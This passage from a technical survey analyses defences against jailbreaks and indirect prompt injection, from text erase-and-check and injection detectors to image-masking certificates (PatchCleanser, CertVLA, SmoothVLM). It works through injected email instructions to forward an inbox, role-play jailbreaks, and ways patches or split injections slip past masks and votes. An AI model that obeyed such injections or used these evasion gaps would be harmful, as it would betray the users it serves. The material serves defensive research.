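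A jailbreak can also have no added part. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested the suffix mode on 100 prompts that make a harmful request through role-play, an invented persona or a hypothetical story. The tests used six open models and deleted the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, against 13.33% with no defence. The filter also classified every shortened version of a prompt the same way, as one would expect if the harm was in the whole story rather than its ending.

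The averages are nearly identical, but the results for individual models changed considerably. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 43% for IBM's Granite 4.1 but rose from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it should not make any model easier to attack. The rise probably reflects variation between runs or some detail of the set-up, so the averages are weak evidence about how much the defence helps. Even so, the defence has a structural weakness against role-play prompts, because deleting the end of one does not uncover a plain harmful request for the filter to recognise.

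### Why the proof does not carry over to injection

The added tokens in a jailbreak disguise a harmful request, whereas in an indirect injection they are themselves the harmful part. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the sender has added a line telling the assistant to forward the inbox. Deleting that line leaves an ordinary email and request. A correct filter judges this version safe, so F(P) = 0 and the inequality becomes EC(Q) ≥ 0, which is true of any defence, including one that never flags anything.

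Replacing the safety filter with one that looks for injected instructions does not fix the proof. Such a filter might well flag the email, but the proof requires a version of it that the attacker has not influenced and that the filter should flag. The only version guaranteed to be free of the attacker's words is the clean email, which the filter should pass.

Refusal is also a worse response to an injection than to a disguised harmful request, because a user who has received an injected email still needs the summary. Kumar and colleagues did not protect safe prompts from attacks meant to get them flagged, because users have little reason to sabotage their own prompts. But a competitor or scammer could add a few alarming words to an email to stop the assistant from processing it.

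The assistant therefore has to decide which version to answer, and the certificate doesn't specify which one is safe. Suppose the email is 100 tokens long and the last 20 are the injection. Of the 1,811 versions in the one-block mode, 1,411 contain the whole injection, 399 contain part of it, and one contains none. If the model follows the injection whenever it is complete, at least 1,411 versions (about 78%) lead to the attacker's action, and a majority vote would choose it.

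Work on images distinguishes two kinds of certificate that differ on exactly this point. *CrossCert* (2024) defines both formally. For a certified image, a recovery defence gives the same label to every attacked version within the stated limits. A detection defence may give a wrong label, but then it must raise an alarm. If g is the defence's label, x the clean image and x′ any allowed attack on it, the two conditions are

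$$\text{recovery: } g(x') = g(x), \qquad \text{detection: } g(x') \ne g(x) \Rightarrow \text{alarm}$$

A detection certificate of this kind would make sense for injections. An assistant could run on every shortened version of the email and raise an alarm if the resulting actions differed, an agreement test that image defences also use. If the injection changed the action, the version without it would produce a different action and trigger the alarm. However, deleting "Thursday" from a harmless delivery notice also changes the summary, so the test is more practical for a fixed set of actions, such as whether to forward mail, than for free text. The test also doesn't give the user a summary.

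Recovery is usually harder to certify. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) applies both kinds of certificate to a model that labels each pixel of a scene. The defence certified detection for 63% of pixels against a patch covering 1% of the image, but recovery for only 46% against a patch half that size. Recovery can also be impossible, as *PatchCensor* (2021) points out, because a patch can hide the part of the image that a classifier needs. Text inserted into a prompt does not have this problem, because the original words are still there.

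The gap between detection and recovery is smaller in theory than in practice. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of a suspicious input for one that the detector accepts, then returns its label. If the attack changed the input by at most ε/2, the search covers the clean original. Any other accepted candidate is at most ε from the original, so a robust detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong. But the search is far too slow to run, and it relies on a fixed set of labels, which an assistant writing summaries does not have.

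### Deleting and comparing in later injection defences

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 delete or weaken part of an agent's input and see what changes, but they do not try every stretch of text. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes spans of untrusted text one at a time and measures how much each removal changes the model's output. If an untrusted span influences the next action more than the user's request does, the defence intervenes. The computation required grows with the number of spans, not with the number of possible starts and lengths. An attacker might be able to defeat this kind of test by repeating the injection in two spans, because removing either one would leave the other in place and the output might barely change.

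*MELON* (2025) instead replaces the user's task with a neutral one that normally needs no tools, runs the agent again on the same tool results and compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the agent makes the same call without the user's request, the call probably came from an injection. The defence does not need to find the injection, so the injection's position and length matter much less than in erase-and-check. But the defence may miss an injection that only falsifies a summary, because it may not trigger a tool call.

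*AttriGuard* (2026) provides some evidence on whether an agent should act on the altered text or use it only as a check. It weakens the untrusted text and tests whether the agent still makes the same tool call. With GPT-4.1-mini and one type of attack, the default setting reduced the attack success rate to zero, and the agent completed 70.6% of tasks without an attack and 67.0% under attack. When the agent worked only from the weakened text, task completion fell to 61.8% without an attack and 54.4% under attack. Weakening the text less raised task completion without an attack to 76.5%, but 12.2% of attacks then succeeded. Replacing a more lenient judge with a strict comparison of tool calls lowered task completion without an attack to 64.7%, so even structured tool calls are not easy to compare.

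Other methods choose one version of the prompt to answer from. *PromptLocate* (2025) divides the text into segments and uses a detector to find the contaminated ones. Phan and colleagues select text by its relevance to the user's question, without trying to identify attacks, and report that their method remains usable against a fully adaptive attacker. Neither method guarantees that the selected text is clean.

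A defence can certify the answer itself when the input comes in separate pieces. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) does this for systems that retrieve several passages before answering a question. It divides the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group alone and combines the answers. A few corrupted passages can affect only a few groups, regardless of the injection's length or position within a passage. Free-text answers are hard to combine because the same answer can appear in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha". The method also needs enough clean passages to outweigh the corrupted ones, so it can't help with a single email.

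### Why deleting tokens does not extend to images

Erase-and-check inspects only text, so it misses instructions in an attached screenshot. With no defence, the image injections in *Repeat-After-Me* succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The same procedure could be applied to image tokens, but a connected region of the picture can be split into several pieces in the token sequence. On Qwen3-VL's 28 × 28 grid, the 320 × 64 strip from the earlier example takes up 20 tokens when it lines up with the squares. These tokens form two rows of ten, and because the model processes the grid row by row, 18 other tokens separate them in the sequence. The one-block mode with d = 20 therefore does not cover the strip. A square patch of 20 × 20 tokens would be split into 20 pieces.

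The proof also relies on deletion restoring the original prompt, which doesn't happen when an attacker edits an image. Adding words to an email leaves the other words intact, but drawing on a screenshot replaces the pixels underneath. Deleting the altered tokens doesn't recover those pixels, and the encoder may already have spread some of the injected content into neighbouring tokens.

Existing defences that mask parts of an image do not try every candidate region. *AMIA* (2025), which targets jailbreaks, blacks out the image patches least similar to the text of the request and passes on a single masked image, so an injection that resembles the request could stay visible. *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes Gradient Token Masking, which uses gradients to choose a small set of image tokens to mask, much as GradEC chooses words. To keep a certificate,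 an image defence needs a full list of two-dimensional masks.

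## Covering an image with a fixed set of masks

The covering condition comes from PatchCleanser, a 2021 defence that uses a fixed set of masks to protect image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a predefined list. PatchCleanser changes only pixels, so it works with any classifier. Each mask hides part of the picture, so the defence relies on the classifier recognising the picture from what is still visible.

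### Two rounds of masking

Suppose an attacker pastes a patch onto a photograph of a dog so that the classifier labels it "cat". In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask in its list to a separate copy of the photograph and classifies every copy. At least one mask hides the whole patch, so at least one copy should get the label "dog". The copies of an unattacked photograph usually all get the same label, in which case the defence returns that label without a second round.

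When the copies disagree, a majority vote would be unsafe because the patch may still be visible in most of them. PatchCleanser instead takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in the list to it, one at a time. If the copy's first mask already hid the patch, a second mask only hides more of the image, and the label should stay the same. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and change the label back to "dog". The defence returns the first minority label that stays the same under every second mask, or the majority label if none does.

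Besides coverage, the proof by Xiang and colleagues needs one condition. Write x ∖ m for the image x with the pixels in m overwritten, F for the classifier and y for the correct label. The classifier must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks from the list M:

$$F(x \setminus (m_0 \cup m_1)) = y \quad \forall\, m_0, m_1 \in M$$

An attacked image x′ differs from x only inside the region Ω, so applying any mask m that contains Ω to both images makes them identical: x′ ∖ m = x ∖ m.

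This rules out every way of returning a wrong label. The copies can't all agree on a wrong label in the first round, because the copy with the patch hidden gets y. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then returns y. The defence also can't fall back on a wrong majority label, because y would then be a minority label and the copy with the patch hidden would have passed the second round.

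Xiang and colleagues compared this guarantee with actual attacks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The attacks reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. PatchCleanser kept 77.2% accuracy against an attack with 100 optimisation steps at one random location, and 69.9% when the attack used twice as many steps and tried ten locations. A better attack might lower accuracy further, but no attack within the limits could push it below the certified 63.6%.

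### The size and number of masks

The defender chooses the patch size p to protect against and the number of masks k to use along each side of the image. For an image n pixels wide, Xiang and colleagues calculate the distance s between the starts of neighbouring masks, and the mask width m, as

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

The hardest patch to cover is one that starts one pixel before the second mask. Counting from 0, it runs from pixel s − 1 to pixel s + p − 2, so the first mask has to be p + s − 1 pixels wide to contain it.

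For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per side, the masks are spaced s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 pixels apart and are m = 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back so that it ends at the image's edge. Six columns and six rows give 36 square masks, each hiding 8.2% of the image. Certifying an image requires classifying it under each of the 36 single masks and each of their 630 pairs, for a total of 666 classifications. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same total for a 6 × 6 set.

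Certification is used only to measure the defence on labelled test images. In use, the defence normally runs the classifier 36 times on a clean photograph and up to 1,296 times on an attacked one. Xiang and colleagues also describe a version that compares copies with different labels in pairs. It needs at most 71 classifications and has the same certified accuracy, but misclassifies more clean photographs.

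With the defence, the best classifier, a vision transformer, reached 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 84.8% without it. Its certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier certified defence tested. Classifying a photograph took 672 milliseconds with 36 masks and 17 milliseconds without the defence. Using four masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%, because each mask then has to be 128 pixels wide and hides about a third of the picture.

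Some photographs cannot be certified with a given set of masks because, as Saha and colleagues point out, a pair of the masks hides the whole object. In others, the classifier fails even though a person could still recognise the object. Saha and colleagues reduced these failures by training on the mask positions that caused the largest errors, which raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%.

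Pictures of text are probably harder to certify, because one mask can hide the stroke that distinguishes two characters. The closest evidence comes from photographs of house numbers. Before any training on masked images, Xiang and colleagues' three classifiers read at least 94% of the digits correctly, but their certified accuracy was 0.9%, 8.8% and 18.4%. The same three types of classifier had certified accuracies between 39% and 78% on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a patch of the same relative size. Training on masked images raised certified accuracy on house numbers to between 57% and 72%. A developer who uses a commercial VLM may not be able to retrain it this way.

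### Attacks that fit in no mask

The certificate depends on the size, shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues' ImageNet results with the vision transformer show how much each affects accuracy.

| Attack allowed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of pixels | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% of pixels | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% of pixels | 59.0% |
| One square, 64 × 64 pixels (8%) | 46.1% |
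| One square, 112 × 112 pixels (25%) | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% of pixels | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% of pixels each | 45.8% |

The last two rows come from a sample of 500 photographs, on which the certified accuracy was 68.2% for one 1% square and 63.2% for one 2% square.

Each row uses a mask list built for that row's attack. A list built for a smaller patch can miss part of a larger one by a single pixel. In the worked example, a 33-pixel patch starting at pixel 32 runs to pixel 64. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. The proof then no longer applies, although one column may not be enough to mislead the classifier.

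A patch of this size has 192 possible starting points along each side, and only four of them (32, 65, 98 and 131) fall in a gap. In a test with random placement, the patch would therefore be fully covered 96% of the time, but an attacker who knows the mask list can place it in a gap.

The defender can allow for a larger patch than expected. Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating the size barely affected clean accuracy but gradually lowered certified accuracy. In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead try to estimate the size from the attacked image. Their method starts with masks at least a quarter the size of the image and shrinks them until they no longer seem to hide the patch. It assumes that the patch covers no more than a quarter of the image and that any visible patch pixel is enough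 to mislead the classifier. A patch that stops working when partly hidden would violate the second assumption, and the search could then settle on masks that are too small.

Masks can miss rendered text because of its shape. A one-line banner 200 pixels wide and 12 high has 2,400 pixels, far fewer than the 4,096 in a 64 × 64 mask, but it is too wide to fit in any of the 36 masks. Xiang and colleagues also ran a test with masks built for six shapes, from a flat strip to a tall column, which together contain every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels. That test wouldn't cover the banner either, because at that limit a banner 200 pixels wide could be only two pixels high, too thin for readable words.

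A defender who expects banners could use masks that span the full width of the image. By the same formula, with six strips, each 47 pixels high, at least one strip will fully cover any horizontal line of text up to 12 pixels high, whatever its width. This takes fewer masks than the square patch needed. However, each strip hides 21% of the image, enough space for nearly four 12-pixel lines, so on a screenshot it would often remove text the user needs.

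A single mask also cannot cover two distant patches, so the first round has to use every pair of masks, or 666 pairs if a mask can be paired with itself. The second round adds another pair, so certification involves every combination of up to four masks, or 66,711 classifications per photograph. For three patches, the total is about 2.4 million. Certification therefore requires much more computation if an attacker can split a message into several pieces, even small ones. The table shows that two 1% squares also lower accuracy more than one 2% square with the same total area.

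### Why the masks belong on pixels

Erase-and-check treats image tokens as a single sequence, which splits up a square patch. In a 24 × 24 grid of tokens read row by row, a 4 × 4 patch becomes four runs of four tokens, with 20 other tokens between one run and the next. Deleting the patch as one continuous block would remove 76 tokens, 60 of them outside the patch. Searching every block of up to 76 tokens would take about 41,000 checks.

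Two-dimensional masks solve the counting problem. With n = 24, p = 4 and k = 6, PatchCleanser's formula gives 36 masks of 7 × 7 tokens, and every 4 × 4 patch fits inside at least one of them.

The certificate still doesn't apply to token masking. Its proof needs x′ ∖ m = x ∖ m, meaning that everything outside the mask is the same in the attacked image as in the clean one. That is true of pixels but not of tokens, because the encoder mixes information between tokens. After a 7 × 7 mask deletes all 16 tokens over the patch and 33 others, the remaining 527 may still carry some of the patch's influence, as the earlier object-removal experiments with LLaVA suggest. Masking tokens by gradient has the same limitation, even when it picks exactly the right ones.

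Masking pixels in the original file avoids this problem, but the encoder then has to process every masked copy separately.

### Attempts to use one round and several labels

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to do without the second round of masking. Their set of masks covers every patch position six times instead of once, so six masked copies should be free of the patch. If all the masked copies get the same label, the defence returns it. If the labels differ, the defence returns the one that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the majority label. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

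CertMask also claims to need less computation than PatchCleanser, because the number of classifications grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. But CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch, its masks are 48 pixels wide, and the formula for the number needed gives 42 × 28 = 1,176. CertMask has to classify every image once with each mask, or 1,176 times, whereas PatchCleanser needs 36 classifications for most clean images and 1,296 at worst.

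The certified accuracy is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues' four theorems concern how many masks cover a patch, and none proves that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose the six copies with the patch hidden get the correct label, "dog", and so does a seventh copy that shows only a sliver of the patch. The other 1,169 get "cat". No label appears exactly six times, so the defence returns the majority label, "cat". A certificate has to rule out such cases, so the 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's figure unless someone proves that the voting rule works.

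*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certification to classifiers that list several objects in one picture. It treats each possible object as a separate yes-or-no question and applies a single-label defence such as PatchCleanser to each. This adds little computation because the defence can reuse the same masked copies for every question.

On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the defended classifier had an average precision of 85.3% on clean images, compared with 91.1% without a defence. Average precision reflects both wrong labels and missed objects. The certified average precision was 44.9%, a cautious estimate because the calculation counts every label it can't certify as an error. The method could also suit an agent that chooses from a fixed list of tools, since each tool could be one of the questions.

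### From labels to robot movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, and outputs a short series of numbers that move a robot arm, rather than a label. Two masked copies of an image will rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even if both movements would pick up the right object. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces exact agreement with agreement within a measured tolerance.

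Each time the robot needs new movements, CertVLA applies one mask i to the image and takes the resulting movement A_i as a candidate. It then adds each second mask j, which gives A_ij, and accepts the candidate if

$$\frac{d(A_{i,j},\, A_i)}{Q_{i,j} + \epsilon} \le \tau \quad \text{for every } j$$

d is the average difference between the two movements, scaled by the range of each coordinate. Q_ij measures how much that pair of masks normally changes the movement, and in the main experiments it is the 95th percentile of the differences in unattacked runs. If a pair of masks tends to hide something important, the movement normally changes more, so the test allows a larger difference. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes. If none passes, it carries out the one with the smallest disagreement found and marks the step as uncertified.

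Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ using a second set of clean runs. For each run, they find the smallest threshold at which every step has at least one passing candidate. They then choose τ so that a new clean run passes with probability at least 1 − α, provided it is statistically like the calibration runs. The main experiments use α = 0.5, which guarantees only that clean runs pass at least half the time. A lower α would let more runs pass but also allow larger differences between the movements.

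The theorem uses the same fact as PatchCleanser's. One of the second masks, j*, hides the whole patch, so the movement it gives is the one the model would have produced from the clean image under the same two masks. An accepted candidate Â must therefore satisfy

$$d(A^{\text{clean}}_{i,j^*},\, \hat{A}) \le \tau\,(Q_{i,j^*} + \epsilon)$$

This holds for any patch content, and for a whole run if every step passes, even if the patch moves between steps. The check needs no correct label, so the robot can run it on new images while it works, whereas PatchCleanser's certificate can be checked only on labelled test images.

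The theorem does not guarantee that the robot completes its task. Consistency is judged against a movement based on an image with two holes in it, so if the holes hide the cup the robot should pick up, a consistent movement may still miss it. Lu and colleagues prove task success only by adding the assumption that every run whose movements stay consistent in this way will succeed, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

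An attacker may also be able to prevent certification. If a patch makes every candidate fail, the robot carries out an uncertified movement, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The robot could stop instead, but an attacker could then use such a patch to halt it at will.

The certificate assumes that, in each camera view, the attack is a single connected region that fits inside a square of known size. Two separate stickers violate this assumption. One sticker might also violate it if the camera on the robot's wrist moves so close that the sticker appears larger than the square. The defender therefore has to choose a square large enough for the closest view, but Lu and colleagues found that allowing a larger region lowered both success and certification rates.

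They tested four models on LIBERO, a simulated set of object-handling tasks, against patches and against adversarial textures on objects. In the table, "completed" means the defended robot finished its task. "Certified" means it finished and every step also passed the test.

| Model | Patch: completed | Patch: certified | Texture: completed | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
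| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The certified rates count successful runs under the attacks that Lu and colleagues tried. An attacker who targeted the agreement test might lower them, so they are not lower limits like PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. The averages also obscure weaker results, such as those on the longest tasks, where the fine-tuned OpenVLA completed only 37% of the runs with adversarial textures.

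Some of these rates are surprisingly high for α = 0.5. If the test runs were like the calibration runs, about half of them should have passed at every step, but at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's runs under patch attack did. Probably either the two sets of runs differed in some way, such as length, or many calibration runs had the same score.

Results on a real robot were weaker. In ten trials of a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded nine times without an attack and four times when attacked with a patch. With CertVLA it succeeded six times under attack, and three of those runs were certified. Chance could easily explain the difference between four and six successes in ten trials.

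The method may also be slow. With the 8 × 8 set of masks that Lu and colleagues use in one comparison, each request for new movements requires between 66 and 4,161 runs of the model.

### Agreement between free-form answers

Chat assistants have the same problem as robots, but there is no natural scale for measuring differences between their answers. Correct summaries differ in wording, so a masking defence for free text must test whether two answers mean the same thing.

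The structure of CertVLA's argument would carry over. If the assistant returned an answer only when the test matched it with the answer under every second mask, at least one of the matching answers would come from an image with the injection hidden. The guarantee would then depend on the test's accuracy. A test that compares wording could miss a single changed digit in an account number, which could send a payment to the wrong person. If the test is itself a language model, an answer influenced by the attacker could contain an instruction aimed at it.

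Masks can also cause disagreement when there is no attack. If the defender knew the dimensions of the 320 × 64 strip of injected text, 36 masks of 416 × 202 pixels would cover every position it could occupy on an 896-pixel screenshot. Each mask would hide about 10% of the screenshot. If one hid Thursday's delivery, the summary of that copy would omit it and disagree with the others. The test could ignore omissions, but then an attacker could remove a delivery from the summary without triggering a disagreement.

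*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides a certificate for VLMs that generate text by extending randomised smoothing rather than using covering masks. Randomised smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and limits how much a small change to the input could alter the overall result. With Gaussian noise, the limit applies to the total size of the change to the pixels, so it suits whole-image perturbations better than a patch or a line of text, where the attacker can set the pixels to any values. The method also leaves text prompts unprotected, because words have no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise.

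A narrower guarantee is easier for agents, because it can apply to a decision instead of an answer. Suppose an email assistant may forward messages only if it asks to do so under every mask. Let g be 1 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't, and let m* be a mask that hides the whole injection. If the assistant would not forward anything when it saw the clean screenshot under m*, then

$$\min_{m \in M} g(x' \setminus m) \;\le\; g(x' \setminus m^*) = g(x \setminus m^*) = 0$$

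and the injection cannot make it forward mail. Erase-and-check took a maximum because one version of the prompt revealed a harmful request. Here a minimum works because one version of the screenshot lacks it.

This rule needs only one round of masking. The same approach could protect details that the assistant copies exactly, such as an email address or a payment amount, by requiring every masked copy to produce the same value, but it can't protect the wording of a message. Requiring agreement would also block a legitimate payment whenever a mask hid the account number, and an attacker could block one deliberately by making a single copy disagree. Xiang and colleagues similarly criticise Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that raises an alarm when there is disagreement, because an attacker can set off the alarm every time. An agent that reads 15 screenshots during a task would need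 540 model runs at 36 masks per screenshot.

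## Masking at random and taking a vote

A fixed set of masks has to match the size and shape of the patch, and a second patch multiplies the work. Random masking doesn't require an estimate of the patch's size or shape. It blanks scattered pixels across the whole image, so some land on the patch wherever it is, and it relies on this damage to stop the patch from working. Sun and colleagues proposed this defence for VLMs in 2024 as SmoothVLM, adapting it from a defence for text.

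### From characters to pixels

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced the text version in *SmoothLLM*. They studied jailbreaks made by GCG, an algorithm that optimises a string of characters to add to a harmful request. These strings worked 98% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model, but randomly altering 10% of a string's characters reduced the success rate to below 1% for some types of change.

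SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. It changes characters throughout the prompt because the defender doesn't know where the attacker's string is. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the defence returns one answer picked at random from those with the majority label.

With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced at scattered positions, the ASR fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Replacing one unbroken run of characters worked less well, leaving the ASR at 39.8% and 11.0%. One reason is that a run can miss the string. The average prompt on Vicuna had 179 characters, 106 of them in the string, so a randomly placed run of 17 characters would miss it about 35% of the time.

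SmoothVLM follows the same procedure with pixels:

1. Make N copies of the image and set a random q% of the pixels in each to zero.
2. Ask the VLM to respond to every copy.
3. Have a second language model judge whether each response matches the attacker's target text.
4. Take a majority vote and return a random response from the winning side.

Sun and colleagues also tried shuffling the colour channels of the chosen pixels and replacing those pixels with random colours. Masking was the most reliable of the three methods.

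### How much of a patch disappears

A 32 × 32 patch has 1,024 pixels. At q = 20% it loses about 205 of them, and in 95% of copies the loss is between roughly 180 and 230. These numbers are the same whether the patch is in the corner, in the centre, or split into several pieces with the same total area.

Random masking therefore treats every position alike, but it does not cover any of them in the sense used for fixed masks. A copy would have to lose all of the attacker's 1,024 pixels, which has a probability of 0.2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁷¹⁶. Typically, about 819 of them reach the model in each copy. Each of Qwen3-VL's image tokens represents an area of the same size, so no token comes close to losing all its pixels either.

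The defence works only if the attack fails without being fully removed. Sun and colleagues call the property they need visual q-instability: once a patch has lost a certain share of its pixels, it stops working except with a small probability ε. Let s be the number of pixels in the patch, t the share it must lose and α the probability that one masked copy defeats the attack. Their bound is then

$$\alpha \ge (1-\epsilon-\mu)\,\Pr\big[B \ge \lceil ts \rceil\big], \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}(s,\,q)$$

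B is the number of patch pixels that the mask covers. The term μ accounts for any harm from masking the rest of the image, and Sun and colleagues give no value for it.

For a patch of 1,024 pixels, this bound changes abruptly when the share of pixels the patch must lose to fail is close to the masking rate. At a masking rate of 20%, practically every copy reaches the threshold if the patch fails after losing 10% of its pixels. If it has to lose 20%, about 51% of copies do. At 22%, about 5% do, and at 25%, fewer than one in 10,000. A patch may also fail before it reaches the threshold, so these figures are not predictions of the ASR. But a defender who wants to rely on the bound has to mask clearly more than the share at which known attacks fail.

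### What the vote adds

Voting over ten copies raises a moderately good chance of success per copy to a very good one overall, but lowers a poor chance further. The required majority is not entirely clear, because Sun and colleagues' formal definition lets the defence succeed with five safe copies out of ten, whereas their algorithm requires six.

| Chance that one copy defeats the attack | At least six of ten | At least five of ten |
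|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 99% |
| 60% | 63% | 83% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 40% | 17% | 37% |

More copies help only if each copy's chance of success is above one half. At 40%, a vote among 100 copies would succeed less than 2% of the time.

The table applies to one attacked image, not to an average over a test set. Suppose masking defeats 80% of attacks on average because four patches in five always fail and the fifth always survives. Voting then leaves the defence's success rate at 80% instead of raising it to 97%. An attacker who can find patches that always survive would succeed every time.

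### Results on two models from 2023

Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM on two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They used 300 adversarial examples, all of which worked on the undefended model, so the ASR started at 100%. The examples came from two white-box attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces makes the image's vectors resemble those of a harmful picture, and Visual Adversarial Examples makes the model more likely to produce harmful text. Both attacks originally altered the whole image slightly, but Sun and colleagues confined them to a patch.

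With ten copies, the ASR was below 5% and came close to zero at higher masking rates. Masking 5% of the pixels was noticeably less effective, especially with few copies. The defence lowered the ASR more on LLaVA-1.5 than on MiniGPT-4. Sun and colleagues don't state the size of the patches, so it is hard to tell how the results would change for larger ones.

Stopping the attack did not always bring back the right answer. Sun and colleagues had Vicuna-30B compare the defended response with the model's response to the original image, and reported that SmoothVLM recovered the original content in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. At the lower end, about a third of the responses no longer followed the attack but still didn't match the model's original description of the picture. On MiniGPT-4, this often happened when the defence used light masking and few copies.

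The text prompt in these tests was also empty, so the model only had to describe the image. A model can still describe a dog with a frisbee when many details are masked, but it can't reliably tell a user the date on a delivery notice if the date itself is masked.

SmoothLLM provides some evidence that randomly changing the prompt reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this loss by answering from the unaltered prompt unless every copy produces a harmful answer. As described, though, this rule would return the jailbroken answer whenever the changes disabled the attack in at least one copy. They report that the variant was about as robust as the original, so the description probably omits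 or reverses a step.

Running SmoothVLM with ten copies took less than a minute per image, whereas making one of the faster attacks took about 30 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage for the defender, but an attacker makes a patch only once and may reach many users with it, while the defender has to generate and judge ten responses for every image, including the harmless ones.

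### Two patches

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues put two patches in each image, again with 300 examples. The attack success rate (ASR) fell as the number of copies rose, for both attacks and all three ways of altering pixels. They also write that higher masking rates led to a higher ASR, but they then cite this as evidence in favour of stronger masking, so they probably meant "lower".

Random masking needs no change to handle a second patch, whereas fixed masks must be applied in every possible pair. The second patch may still help the attacker, because if each patch can carry out the attack alone, a copy is safe only when masking disables both. Suppose masking disables each patch independently with probability 0.8. A copy is then safe with probability 0.64, and the chance that at least six of ten copies are safe drops from 97% with one patch to 73% with two. With three such patches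 it would be about 41%. Sun and colleagues don't say whether each of their patches could work alone, so their experiment may not have tested this kind of duplication.

### The attacker who optimises through the masking

Randomised defences have often failed against attackers who know about them. The standard attack method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an attack for its average effect over the defence's random choices. Sun and colleagues tried EOT by masking the patch at random during optimisation, but the resulting patches had a very low attack success rate (ASR).

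This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the optimisation never reached its target loss. Sun and colleagues estimate that the Jailbreak in Pieces attack needs a loss below 0.4 to succeed, and with masking the loss was still above that after 8,000 steps, or about 50 minutes on one A100. The attack failed within that budget, but a patch that survives masking could still exist. For the other attack, Sun and colleagues argue that EOT would take at least ten times as much computation, which they consider intractable, but some attackers could run one graphics processor for several hours.

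According to its paper, SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to whole-image perturbations, and a stronger attack outside its threat model might defeat it.

Robey and colleagues' adaptive test has a similar limitation. SmoothLLM changes characters in a prompt, which is not differentiable, so they optimised attacks against a substitute that alters tokens instead, and then tried those attacks on SmoothLLM itself. The attacks were no stronger than ordinary GCG attacks. This could be because SmoothLLM is robust or because the substitute didn't approximate it well.

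### A judge that knows the attacker's target

A more basic problem for deployment is that SmoothVLM's judge needs the attacker's target text, which a deployed assistant doesn't have. SmoothLLM's judge doesn't need it, because it only checks whether a response is harmful. Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM's judge an oracle and replace it with Vicuna-30B, but Vicuna also receives the target text.

An assistant that did have the target would hardly need a vote, because it could return any response that doesn't match it. Even if each masked copy defeats the attack only 40% of the time, at least one of ten copies is safe in 99.4% of cases, whereas a majority of six or more is safe in only 17%. The reported ASRs are therefore best read as measures of how often masking disrupts these patches, not as results for a complete defence.

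A general judge of harm could replace the oracle in some uses. Both attacks in the experiments aimed at harmful content, so a moderation model might have caught many of the responses. But a summary that gives Friday as the delivery day instead of Thursday contains nothing harmful for it to detect. Such judges also make mistakes when inputs are damaged. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges classified this reply as a jailbreak. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) also raises the concern that a second model used for judging may itself need defending.

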